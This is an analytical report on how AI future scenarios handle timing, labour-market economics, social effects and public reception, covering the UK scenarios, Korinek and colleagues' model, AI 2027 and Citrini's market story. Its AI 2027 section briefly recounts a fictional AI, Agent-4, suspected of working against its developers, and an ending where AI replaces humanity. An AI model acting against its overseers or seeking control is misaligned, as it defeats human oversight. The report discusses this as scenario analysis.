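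Much of the dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI is coming soon. This lets scenario writers describe the early years in a way that both groups would find believable. The story then has to branch at the point where AI may or may not become able to do research without people.

### Four ways to write about timing

The UK's five scenarios all describe 2030 but differ in how far AI has advanced by then. A department can therefore test its plans against the same budget year in every scenario, and a minister can compare the results.

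The Forecasting Research Institute also used the end of 2030 when it asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and is better than any human software engineer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant that does not transform society. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert thought 23 per cent of the panel would eventually judge the rapid scenario closest to reality, and 28 per cent the slow one. The experts were predicting how panellists would vote, which is not quite the same as estimating the probability of each scenario.

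A scenario that ends on a fixed date leaves out whatever happens just after it. The UK's Transformation Economy scenario, for example, doesn't show whether the remote workers still without jobs in 2030 are back at work by 2033 or never work again. In the Slow Burn scenario, progress might speed up in 2031, and a department that assumed it would stay slow could cancel something it will need.

The slowest scenario also has to allow for progress stopping. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that even the panel's slow scenario described something close to AGI. Respondents who expected progress to stop had to choose a future they didn't believe in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by including a scenario from the OECD, an intergovernmental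 economic organisation, in which progress stalls after 2025. But that scenario is already out of date. METR's 80 per cent measure was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the result published in May was twice that. Progress could still stall, but the scenario would have to start later and from a higher level.

Another option is to keep the events and their order but change the speed of the story, as the AI Futures Project now does with AI 2027. If the story places an event 18 months after publication and the world moves at 75 per cent of the story's pace, the event comes after 24 months. At 60 per cent, it comes after 30. In August 2026 the group used this method to calculate that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the story's pace, or early 2028 at 60 per cent.

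A scenario with a floating date remains usable after a delay. It also encourages readers to tie preparations to events, so that an agency acts when AI can do a certain kind of work rather than on a set date. The drawback is that events are not all delayed by the same amount. By August 2026, AI capability was somewhat behind the story's schedule, but China's consolidation of its AI projects, which the story had placed in mid-2026, did not seem to have happened at all. Elections stay on schedule, so if a crisis moves from 2027 to 2029, a different American president has to deal with it, and the story may need rewriting from that point.

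AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) treats rival predictions about AI and jobs as successive stages. In the near term, certain occupations lose jobs while new jobs appear elsewhere, as in earlier waves of automation. In the medium term, AI does whole streams of work, job losses spread, and governments that depend on payroll taxes run short of money. In the long term, machines do most valuable work, and people need income from a source other than wages. The article matches policies to each stage, such as wage insurance in the first, tax reform in the second, and public ownership of shares in AI companies in the third.

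This approach lets people who disagree work on one plan, and groundwork for the early stages, such as better benefit systems, remains useful in the later ones. But the article gives no firm dates for the stages, which makes it hard to say when to move money from one to the next. It also assumes that the sceptics are right about the beginning and the other camp is right about the end, although some sceptics doubt that the end will ever come. In a fast takeoff, the middle stage might be too short for a government to pass a tax law. AI Frontiers allows for stages overlapping, but not for one being skipped.

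The appliedAI Institute instead looks only 36 months ahead, because it thinks projections beyond that are too uncertain to be useful for decisions. It recommends revisiting the assumptions every year. Within that period, it gives a 5 per cent chance that capability levels off, a 50 per cent chance that it continues at its recent pace, and a 45 per cent chance that it accelerates. It describes these as projections of capability, not full scenarios, because organisations and governments could respond to each in many ways.

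Three years is short enough for readers to take the odds seriously, and few plans will become badly out of date between annual revisions. But many decisions take longer than three years to have any effect. The institute notes that data centres announced today will mostly open towards the end of its 36 months or later, so a city deciding whether to approve one learns little about the years when it would operate. The same is true for a university considering a new degree course. A short horizon suits a company choosing software much better than a ministry reforming pensions.

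### The year in the title

AI 2027 has a date in its name, but its authors' views on timing changed while they were writing it. When they began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median at the time. Astral Codex Ten's post announcing the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

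The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two men's medians up to January 2026. The April figures come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported that month.

| | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begun) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
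| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When AI 2027 came out, neither of them thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. They did think 2027 was the most likely single year, which is compatible with a later median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of arrival is 15 per cent before 2027, 20 per cent during 2027, 16 per cent during 2028, and smaller in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the total passes 50 per cent, and there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

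Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to mean that its authors were confident about that year. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied this. Several newspapers had also compared the earlier estimate of the most likely year with a new model's output, which made the change look larger than it was. They attributed the model's default result to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings. One headline said that a leading expert had delayed AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

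The delay that newspapers reported was real. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved back by about two and a half years since AI 2027 was published, and the group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. But by August his median was November 2028, close to where it had been at publication. Readers who remembered only the headline would have thought he was still moving the date back.

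Giving a range of dates avoids some of this trouble. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. Readers are unlikely to mistake that for confidence in one year, but a range is much less memorable than a single date, and "plausible" could mean almost any probability. If writers want a year in the title, it would help to print their median and their most likely year beside it from the start.

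### When a reform takes four years

A government can decide when to start preparing without settling on an arrival date for transformative AI. Suppose, for illustration, that it is considering a new system of income support that would take four years to set up. Suppose also that the chance that AI will begin to have large effects on jobs is 25 per cent within four years and 45 per cent within eight.

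If the government starts now, the system will be ready in year four, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the effects begin before then. If it waits four years to start, the system will be ready in year eight, and the chance that the effects begin first rises by 20 percentage points to 45 per cent.

An official who looked only at the median would probably wait, because on these numbers the effects are more likely than not to begin after year eight. If nothing has happened after four years, however, the original estimates imply a chance of 20/75, or about 27 per cent, that the effects begin in the next four. The government would then face slightly worse odds than it does today, and the reform would still be four years from completion.

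If being late would cost £10 billion, the extra 20 percentage points of risk add £2 billion, on average, to the cost of waiting. Waiting still makes sense if it would save the government more than that, perhaps because officials would know by then which workers need help and could design a cheaper system.

It may be better to split the work. Drafting the law and improving the payment systems might take two of the four years and be useful in any case. A government that did this part now could wait until year four to decide on the rest and still finish in year six. If the added risk is spread evenly between years four and eight, its chance of being late would be about 35 per cent.

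Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can base workforce policy on the effects they observe in the labour market, since these should appear later than the AI capabilities that cause them. This works for a measure that takes a few months, but a four-year reform that begins when the effects appear would not be finished until four years later. AI Frontiers reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want governments to begin experimenting now with giving citizens a share of the nation's capital, because spreading ownership widely would take several decades. At that pace, governments would have little time even if transformative AI did not arrive until 2050.

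## From AI capability to jobs, wages and daily life

The income-support example started from a chance that AI would begin to have large effects on jobs within four or eight years. Nobody can work out that chance from a list of what AI can do, because AI that drafts contracts well could leave lawyers with less, more or different work. Economists who write scenarios usually try to find out which by breaking jobs into tasks.

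### A job as a bundle of tasks

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a September 2026 website that explains the company's economic scenarios to the public, uses a nurse as an example of how AI could change a job. The nurse checks on patients, draws blood, decides which new arrivals need attention first, records vital signs and orders supplies. AI could leave some tasks alone, such as bathing a patient, and help with others, such as drafting discharge instructions. It could take over the charts and supply orders completely. It could also create new tasks, such as reviewing a care plan proposed by an AI system. Older technology changed nursing in the same ways. Hardly any nurses now write charts on paper, and 30 years ago nobody monitored patients remotely.

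Suppose a ward has ten nurses and AI takes over tasks that fill a fifth of their time. Eight nurses could do the remaining work, so the hospital could cut two jobs, or it could keep all ten nurses and give patients more attention. AI can do the same things in both cases, but the number of nurses depends on whether the hospital has more patients to treat and the money to treat them.

The Government Office for Science makes a similar distinction in the evidence behind its UK scenarios. It classes about 70 per cent of British jobs as "exposed", meaning that AI's abilities overlap with the job's tasks, compared with about 60 per cent across advanced economies. Exposed jobs include those of managers, whom AI seems more likely to help than to replace, so it would be misleading to report the figure as "70 per cent of jobs at risk".

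### The inputs to the model

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the task view to model the American economy up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, so a company that sells AI is behind it, but anyone can check the equations and assumptions. The model divides workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, about 62 per cent of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other group is everyone else, from electricians to cleaners. In the model, AI can affect only the tasks of knowledge workers.

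Three inputs describe how much AI does. The first, affected tasks (*m*), is the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with. The second, diffusion (*d*), is the share of that work for which people use AI. If AI can review contracts but firms use it for only four reviews in ten, *d* is 0.4 for that task. The third, gain per task (*a*), is the improvement in productivity each time someone uses AI, written as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.30 means about 35 per cent more output for the same effort, 0.45 means 57 per cent more, and 0.80 means a little more than double the output.

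Three more inputs describe how hard this is on workers. The automation share is the fraction of AI-assisted work that AI does without a worker. The reinstatement ratio is the amount of new work for people that appears for each unit of work automated. The search discount measures how hard it is to change occupation. In normal times it is 0.17, which means looking for a job in the other group is 17 per cent as effective as looking in one's own.

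| Input, at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks, *m* | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion, *d* | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of work done with AI, *m* × *d* | 4% | 12% | 30% |
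| Average gain across all work, *m* × *d* × *a* | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |

The values for 2030 are assumptions, but they start from measurements. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set *m* at 0.14, based on the work tasks for which people use Anthropic's model Claude, and *d* at 0.10, based largely on Census Bureau surveys of firms. Multiplying the two gives the share of American work done with AI, 1.4 per cent. By 2030, three and a half years later, that share roughly triples in the modest scenario and grows 21-fold in the extreme one.

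Some evidence also supports the inputs for disruption. About half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, as does about three quarters of its use through other companies' software. Research on earlier technology found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in America from 1947 to 1987, and ran at about half that rate over the next 30 years. The modest scenario therefore continues recent history, while in the extreme one, AI creates no new work for people.

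### From tasks to GDP

The average gain of 0.054 in the substantial scenario applies only to work that people did before AI. Labour earns about 60 per cent of American income, and the other 40 per cent goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. The gain for the economy as a whole is therefore smaller:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3 per cent.

In the full model, productivity rises by 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario, 3.1 per cent in the substantial one and 13.4 per cent in the extreme one. A rise in productivity means that the same number of workers and machines produce more.

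GDP rises by more than this because automation also makes firms want more capital. An AI system that reviews contracts, for example, needs computers in a data centre. The extra demand raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. In the substantial scenario, the annual return rises from 6.5 to 7.0 per cent, and the country has 13.8 per cent more capital than it would without AI. Because capital earns a little over 40 per cent of income in that scenario, the extra capital raises output by a little over 5 per cent. Higher unemployment lowers output by about half a per cent. Together, these effects and the initial gain come close to the model's figure of 8.3 per cent.

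The same rough sum works for the other scenarios. In the modest scenario, productivity adds 0.7 per cent to GDP and extra capital adds 0.9 per cent, for a total of 1.6 per cent. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 per cent larger, which adds more than 20 per cent to output, while unemployment subtracts about 5 per cent. With the productivity gain included, GDP is about a third higher, close to the full model's result of 32.4 per cent. In every scenario, extra capital adds more to GDP than the productivity gain does.

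Korinek and colleagues present most of their results as differences from the path the economy would have followed without AI.

| Result, at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
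| Knowledge workers' wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Knowledge jobs, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

### Who gets the gains

In this model, AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces her add equally to productivity if they save the same amount of money. But when AI takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is tiny.

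In the substantial scenario, AI takes over 9 per cent of all the work that people did, which is three quarters of 12 per cent. New tasks replace about a quarter of that, so people lose a little under 7 per cent of their work overall. They lose 1 per cent in the modest scenario and 27 per cent in the extreme one. The loss therefore grows much faster than the use of AI, which is only seven and a half times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

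In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent while the economy grows by about a third. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is roughly 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital. Among workers, a large amount of income shifts from knowledge workers to everyone else.

Other workers gain because their work becomes the bottleneck. If AI makes designs for buildings and permit applications cheap, more projects start, and each still needs electricians and bricklayers. The model assumes that different kinds of work are poor substitutes for one another, so extra designs cannot make up for a shortage of builders.

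Anthropic's wage figures are easy to misread because they compare each scenario with a path without AI, on which wages grow by about 1.7 per cent a year after inflation. Relative to that path, Anthropic describes knowledge workers' wages as "essentially flat" in the substantial scenario and as falling by more than 10 per cent in the extreme one. A knowledge worker in the substantial scenario would therefore earn between 5 and 6 per cent more in 2030 than in mid-2026, and one who kept her job in the extreme scenario would earn about 6 per cent less.

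### Why displaced workers stay unemployed

About 0.6 per cent of knowledge workers leave their jobs in a normal month, so an employer who needs slightly fewer people can avoid layoffs by not replacing those who leave. This is enough in the modest scenario, but in the extreme one employers want to cut staff much faster than people leave.

If pay could fall immediately, many of these people could stay in their jobs for less money. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay adjusts slowly, with half the gap between current pay and the level at which everyone would have work closing each year. The results depend heavily on this speed, which nobody knows. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, knowledge workers' wages are 42 per cent below the path without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of them are unemployed. With very rigid pay, their wages are 2.8 per cent above that path, but 24 per cent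 of them are unemployed. The published figures of 11.5 and 17.9 per cent assume a speed between these two cases.

People who lose knowledge jobs can look for work in the other group, where employers are hiring, but a software engineer cannot become an electrician in a month. The search discount represents this difficulty. In American records from 2010 to 2019, about 19 per cent of unemployed knowledge workers who found a job found it in the other group. The figure was 28 per cent for sales and office staff and 10 per cent for managers and professionals. The paper sets the discount lower in the harsher scenarios, on the assumption that switching would be even harder if many people tried it at once.

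In the extreme scenario, knowledge jobs equal to roughly 13 per cent of the workforce disappear, while other occupations add jobs equal to about 5 per cent. Unemployment rises by almost exactly the difference, 8 per cent of the workforce. In the substantial scenario, the loss is much smaller, and new jobs in other occupations offset about 70 per cent of it. In the UK's Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, half of the replaced workers find new jobs, but that figure does not come from a model.

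### Two years of output in three and a half

The assumption about capital deserves more attention than it gets on the website. Korinek and colleagues put America's capital stock at about three and a half times its annual output. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56 per cent more capital by 2030 than it would otherwise have had, which is equal to nearly two years' output (0.56 × 3.5 = 1.96). Investors would have to provide this on top of ordinary investment, mostly within three and a half years. In the substantial scenario, the extra investment is about half a year's output.

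The paper does not model where the savings would come from. It acknowledges that its assumption is more generous than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest, but defends it on the grounds that investors around the world finance data centres, which take only a year or two to build. That may be right for the substantial scenario but is hard to believe for the extreme one.

If capital is harder to obtain, people lose tasks to machines while the machines stay scarce and expensive. In a rerun of the paper's scenarios with a much less responsive supply of capital, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 per cent higher instead of 32, and the average wage is 9.2 per cent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 per cent higher. Even in the substantial scenario, the average wage is 1.6 per cent lower. Anthropic lists rising average wages among the findings that hold across all three scenarios,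 but this finding seems to be one of the least secure.

### What the model leaves out

Eighteen economists commented on a draft. Because of their comments, the model now lets the return on capital rise and gives the two groups of workers separate wages. Anthropic also lists the remaining criticisms and agrees that many are limitations of the current version.

The division into two groups is very coarse. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, and both groups start on the same pay. A knowledge worker who moves to the other group immediately earns its wage, which by 2030 in the extreme scenario is about 50 per cent higher than the wage for knowledge workers. In reality, workers who lose a job and change occupation usually take a pay cut, and the paper cites losses of 10 to 20 per cent among displaced workers. The model can estimate how many people would have to move, but it is of little use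 for estimating what they would lose by moving.

The coarse grouping of occupations also affects the example of the nurse. Both the paper and the website mention nursing as a job that displaced knowledge workers might move to. But the paper classes healthcare practitioners as knowledge workers, and the official American category for healthcare practitioners includes registered nurses. So the nurse who has more time for her patients on the website belongs to the group whose pay falls in the extreme scenario. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and nursing is a good example of why. There is plenty of unmet need for care, and AI can do few of the tasks that require a nurse's hands.

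Korinek and colleagues' model has no advanced robots, and it stops at 2030 largely because AI might later do physical work too. The large rise in other workers' wages depends on those workers remaining scarce, so it could reverse quickly if robots improved. The UK scenarios are less reassuring, because in Transformation Economy job displacement in manufacturing is already growing in 2030 as robots and driverless vehicles improve.

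Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. The paper defends both scenarios by comparing them with published estimates. The modest scenario is close to the estimates of the economist Daron Acemoglu and the OECD, and the extreme one is close to AI 2027 and studies of growth under AGI. The comparison shows that serious people hold both views, but the paper gives no probabilities.

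More than one reviewer thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, partly because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments. The paper calls this estimate a likely lower bound. The model also does not directly simulate the feedback in which better AI builds better AI. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require this kind of self-improvement, but the model accounts for it only through the high values chosen for the inputs, so it cannot help anyone judge whether self-improvement will happen.

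Like the UK scenarios, the model leaves out any response from government. It also leaves out the effect on shops when a fifth of office workers lose their salaries. In a normal recession, people who lose their jobs spend less, so businesses sell less and lay off more people. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral and list it as a possible extension. Several reviewers pointed out that the model also omits the extra demand created by building data centres. The spiral would probably make the extreme scenario worse, while the building work would help for as long as it lasted.

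### Scenarios in which demand falls

The Government Office for Science does allow for falling demand. Its report includes a table of economic assumptions for each scenario, covering how fast firms adopt AI, how this affects productivity, and whether people still have money to spend.

| Scenario | Speed of adoption | Productivity | Growth and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Like electricity in the early 20th century | Modest gains, confined to early adopters | Slightly higher growth, stable spending |
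| Open Frontier | Like the internet in the early 21st century | Considerable gains, very uneven between firms | Considerably higher growth, spending under pressure |
| Augmented Growth | Like smartphones in the 2010s | Substantial gains across the economy | A boom, with higher real wages for most people |
| Transformation Economy | Faster than any precedent | Substantial savings on labour, but much of the profit goes abroad | Lower growth, as lost jobs and wages reduce spending |
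| Take-Off | Faster than any precedent | Gains without recent precedent | Rapid growth, sustained by the rich and by investment |

Mass job losses occur in both the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, but the economy does badly in the first and grows quickly in the second. In Transformation Economy, people without jobs cut their spending, and the firms that replaced them with AI pay much of what they save on wages to American AI companies. In Take-Off, owners of capital spend heavily on luxuries and invest in British AI infrastructure, which makes up for what everyone else can no longer buy. The economists' model is closer to Take-Off because it assumes that somebody will always buy what the economy produces.

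Which of these is more plausible depends on where the owners live and what they do with the money. This may explain part of the difference between the two reports, since the United States has most of the leading AI companies and Britain would be paying them. The slump in Transformation Economy is probably also deeper because the scenario leaves out the tax cuts or extra spending that governments usually use to fight recessions.

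The UK table has no numbers, and its descriptions are hard to use in a budget. In the full account of Transformation Economy, AI "reduces economic growth" at one point, while at another, weaker demand cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought. The first could mean a recession and the second a fairly ordinary year, and a finance ministry would plan differently for each.

Where the Government Office for Science gives a benchmark, it expects much less growth than the economists do. Even in Take-Off, where AI is better than experts, growth only reaches the level of the post-war boom, which in Britain was a few per cent a year. In the American model's extreme scenario, AI can affect about four fifths of knowledge work, yet the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. The countries differ, but hardly enough to explain this gap. The two teams appear to disagree widely about how much growth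 a given level of AI would bring, so a planner who took the AI capabilities from one set of scenarios and the growth figures from the other would be combining incompatible assumptions.

### Korinek's earlier scenarios

Anton Korinek, who led the 2026 paper, had been writing economic scenarios for AI for several years. He presented three to the US Senate in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (Korinek, 2023). In the first, AI automates some tasks and creates others, as the steam engine and electricity did. In the second, his baseline, AI reaches human level at all work after 20 years. In the third, machines can do all cognitive work within five years, by late 2028. He gave each scenario a probability of at least 10 per cent.

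Korinek argued that if AI can do all cognitive work more cheaply than people, nobody will pay a person much more for that work than it costs to run the AI. If robots can do the physical work, the same limit applies to everyone's wages. To the usual objection that the economy has always created new jobs to replace the old ones, he answered that every new job combines abilities people already have, so machines with all those abilities could do the new jobs too. He allowed for two exceptions: work that customers prefer a human to do, and work that society reserves for humans on ethical grounds or to keep control of AI. He doubted that these would be enough to keep wages at their present level.

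He expected AGI to bring mass impoverishment unless there was major reform. In the 2026 model, average wages rise even in the extreme scenario, mainly because the model never reaches the level of automation his earlier argument was about. People still do all the physical work and about half of the knowledge work, and their labour is valuable because the economy cannot do without it. The "extreme" scenario of 2026 is therefore milder than the one he called "aggressive" in 2023.

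Korinek and Suh published another scenario analysis in 2024, which the 2026 paper cites among the studies of AGI and growth that readers should compare with the extreme scenario. The 2023 scenarios differed mainly in when AGI would arrive, while the 2026 scenarios all describe the same date and differ in measurable inputs. Two economists who disagree can therefore at least find out whether they disagree about *m*, *d* or something else.

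Other experts at the same Senate forum saw the problem differently. A speaker from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, expected job losses from AI to be "very manageable" and thought automation was essential for raising wages (ITIF, *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate AI Insight*, 2023). Acemoglu, in *Written Comments for US Senate AI Insight Workforce Forum* (2023), argued that AI could raise both productivity and wages if developers built tools to complement workers. He said the industry was instead heading towards automation and surveillance, and he wanted governments to change its direction.

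Acemoglu's objection still applies to the 2026 model, in which technology determines the share of work that is automated and firms take that share as given. If he is right, policy partly determines the share, and a government that treats 0.75 as a fact about AI will overlook its own ability to change it.

### Care, school and company

For most people, a scenario about AI is also about who looks after their parents, what their children learn and whom they talk to in the evening. The Government Office for Science covers more of these subjects than most scenario reports do, but usually in a sentence or two. It admits that its six uncertainties do not focus on social effects, and suggests that departments develop subjects such as loneliness, job quality and participation in education themselves.

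The most vivid descriptions are of companionship. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and become less resilient and less interested in forming human relationships. In Take-Off, people talk to AI for hours a day and many of the young prefer it to human friends, while others campaign for AI to have rights. Slow Burn has the least social disruption from AI at work and Take-Off has the most, so the problem apparently doesn't depend on job losses or very advanced AI. The other three scenarios don't mention it, so a reader could easily conclude that companions are a danger in only some futures, although the report warns that a point made in one scenario may apply to all of them.

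The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios contain the same sentence on healthcare, about better access, diagnosis and personalised care plans. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, public attitudes discourage the use of AI in some areas of healthcare, education and criminal justice. None of the scenarios describes a visit to the doctor or explains who would be responsible if the AI were wrong.

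The scenarios cover schools in even less detail. In Take-Off, AI that surpasses human intelligence "raises fundamental questions about the purpose of education", but the scenario doesn't answer them. The material on jobs is more useful to a parent. In the scenarios with heavy job losses, firms almost stop hiring beginners, and in Transformation Economy they still want experienced experts. A child who is 14 in 2026 will turn 18 in 2030, and her family might reasonably ask how anyone would gain experience when firms hire so few beginners.

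The scenarios also deal with trust. In Slow Burn, fake images and video distort major news events, and hostile states use AI agents to sway voters before elections. In Augmented Growth, people trust AI fairly well because it has improved public services, though they trust other people more. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice was rated more highly. That preference could protect many jobs in care and teaching, but no scenario includes an estimate of how many, or of how long the preference would last among people who grew up talking to AI.

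Accounts of this future include almost nothing about how people would spend their time. Korinek told the Senate that a decent living without having to work could let people find new sources of meaning and deeper relationships. The UK scenarios describe protests and long conversations with chatbots. Neither describes an ordinary week for someone who lost an office job at 45 and has not found another.

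The economic model leaves out most of this. Korinek and colleagues note that they put no value on AI used at home, which GDP largely excludes. If AI saved a woman an hour a day of paperwork for her disabled father, the model would not include the value of that hour.

Families could still learn more from the existing figures than they do now. Most of the cost of home care is wages. In the extreme scenario, care workers belong to the group whose pay is 34 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, while the pay of an office worker who keeps her job is 11.5 per cent lower. She would therefore have to work about 50 per cent longer than she would have without AI to pay for an hour of care for her mother. If she lost her job, she would have time to provide the care herself but would no longer have her salary.

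The UK's Take-Off scenario also includes rising prices for in-person services. In Transformation Economy, carers might instead become easier to find and cheaper to hire, because many displaced workers move into care, hospitality and construction over the following decade, for much lower pay than they earned before. None of the scenarios covers what a family would pay for care.

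## Writing scenarios for readers who are not experts

Most people meet scenarios about AI as stories, headlines and interactive websites, not as tables of economic inputs. Writers have to decide whether to tell one story or several, whether to invent characters or summarise, whether to include dates and odds, and whether to describe what AI does in technical terms or compare it with something familiar. There is fairly good evidence on some of these choices, though little of it comes from scenarios about AI.

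### One story in detail

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the best-known single story about AI's future. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each later period in order until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player acts out the aims of an assigned role, and on comments from more than 100 people.

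Four researchers worked out the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits him with "the fun parts". His rewriting probably helped many people get through a long text about computing power and training methods. But a good stylist makes weakly supported passages as readable as strong ones. The team considers its account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than what follows, and thinks the progress described for 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. This explanation is in a note outside the main story, where a hurried reader can easily miss it.

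AI 2027 uses invented names for its leading company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real company, although many readers will think of OpenAI. The AI systems are named Agent-1 to Agent-5, which makes the series of software releases easy to follow. The names also make each system seem like a character with a will of its own, before the scenario gives reasons to think it would have one.

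The story splits into two endings in October 2027. A newspaper has published a leaked memo in which OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, with DeepCent only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and by 2035 AI has replaced humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it restricts Agent-4, and people keep control. The race ending came first, and the more hopeful slowdown ending was added later, starting from roughly the same premises.

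Two endings show readers that the outcome depends on a decision, and which decision it is. But the endings share everything before October 2027, including very fast progress, so comparing them doesn't help readers understand what might happen if AI improves slowly. A set of contrasting scenarios covers that possibility but is harder to remember.

### Who read it, and what they took from it

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched a long interview with two of the authors, according to the AI Futures Project. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on a *New York Times* technology podcast and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Few documents about AI policy reach such different audiences. However, the visitor count doesn't show how many people reached either ending.

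Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. One answer cannot show how the story affected his views, and he took the question seriously. But he talked mainly about the race with China, although *AI 2027* was written mainly out of worry about losing control of AI. A thriller about two rival powers may well leave readers thinking more about the rivalry than about that risk.

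Headlines shortened the story further. Douthat published his conversation with Kokotajlo as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), and the newspaper ran it under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", which leaves out the slowdown ending. Writers who publish two endings should probably expect most people to hear about the more frightening one.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, read part of the AI 2027 scenario in draft. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he praises it as a thriller but objects to it as a forecast, because he thinks it relies more on storytelling than on evidence. He also fears that it helps the companies it warns about, because investors who come to believe that AGI is close and governments that fear a Chinese lead may give them more money.

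### A story that names real companies

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story written with Alap Shah in the form of a market report dated June 2028. In SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary, AI improves, companies need fewer workers, office layoffs increase, the people laid off spend less, and firms with shrinking profits invest in yet more AI. Citrini called the story a thought exercise and a "scenario, not a prediction". Unlike AI 2027, it discusses real companies that might suffer.

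Share prices fell the next day. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 1.04 per cent and the Nasdaq 1.13 per cent, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*. American Express fell 7.2 per cent and the delivery company DoorDash 6.6 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

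Both "might" and "partly" are needed because there were other possible causes. President Trump had threatened to raise global tariffs to 15 per cent, and tension with Iran was growing. The Edge Singapore also listed a warning about software companies from the investor and author Nassim Taleb, and a blog post from Anthropic about using its coding tool to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. IBM's shares fell 13 per cent, their worst day since 2000, and Anthropic's post explains that fall much better than Citrini's story does.

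The evidence for Citrini's influence is strongest for the companies it discussed. American Express fell about six percentage points more than the S&P 500, and market reports linked the fall to research about AI and job losses. But investors were selling payment and software companies generally that day. A proper test would compare the companies in the story with similar ones that it left out. The timing of the fall does little to isolate the story's effect, because the story came out while the market was closed and Monday's prices reflected all the weekend's news.

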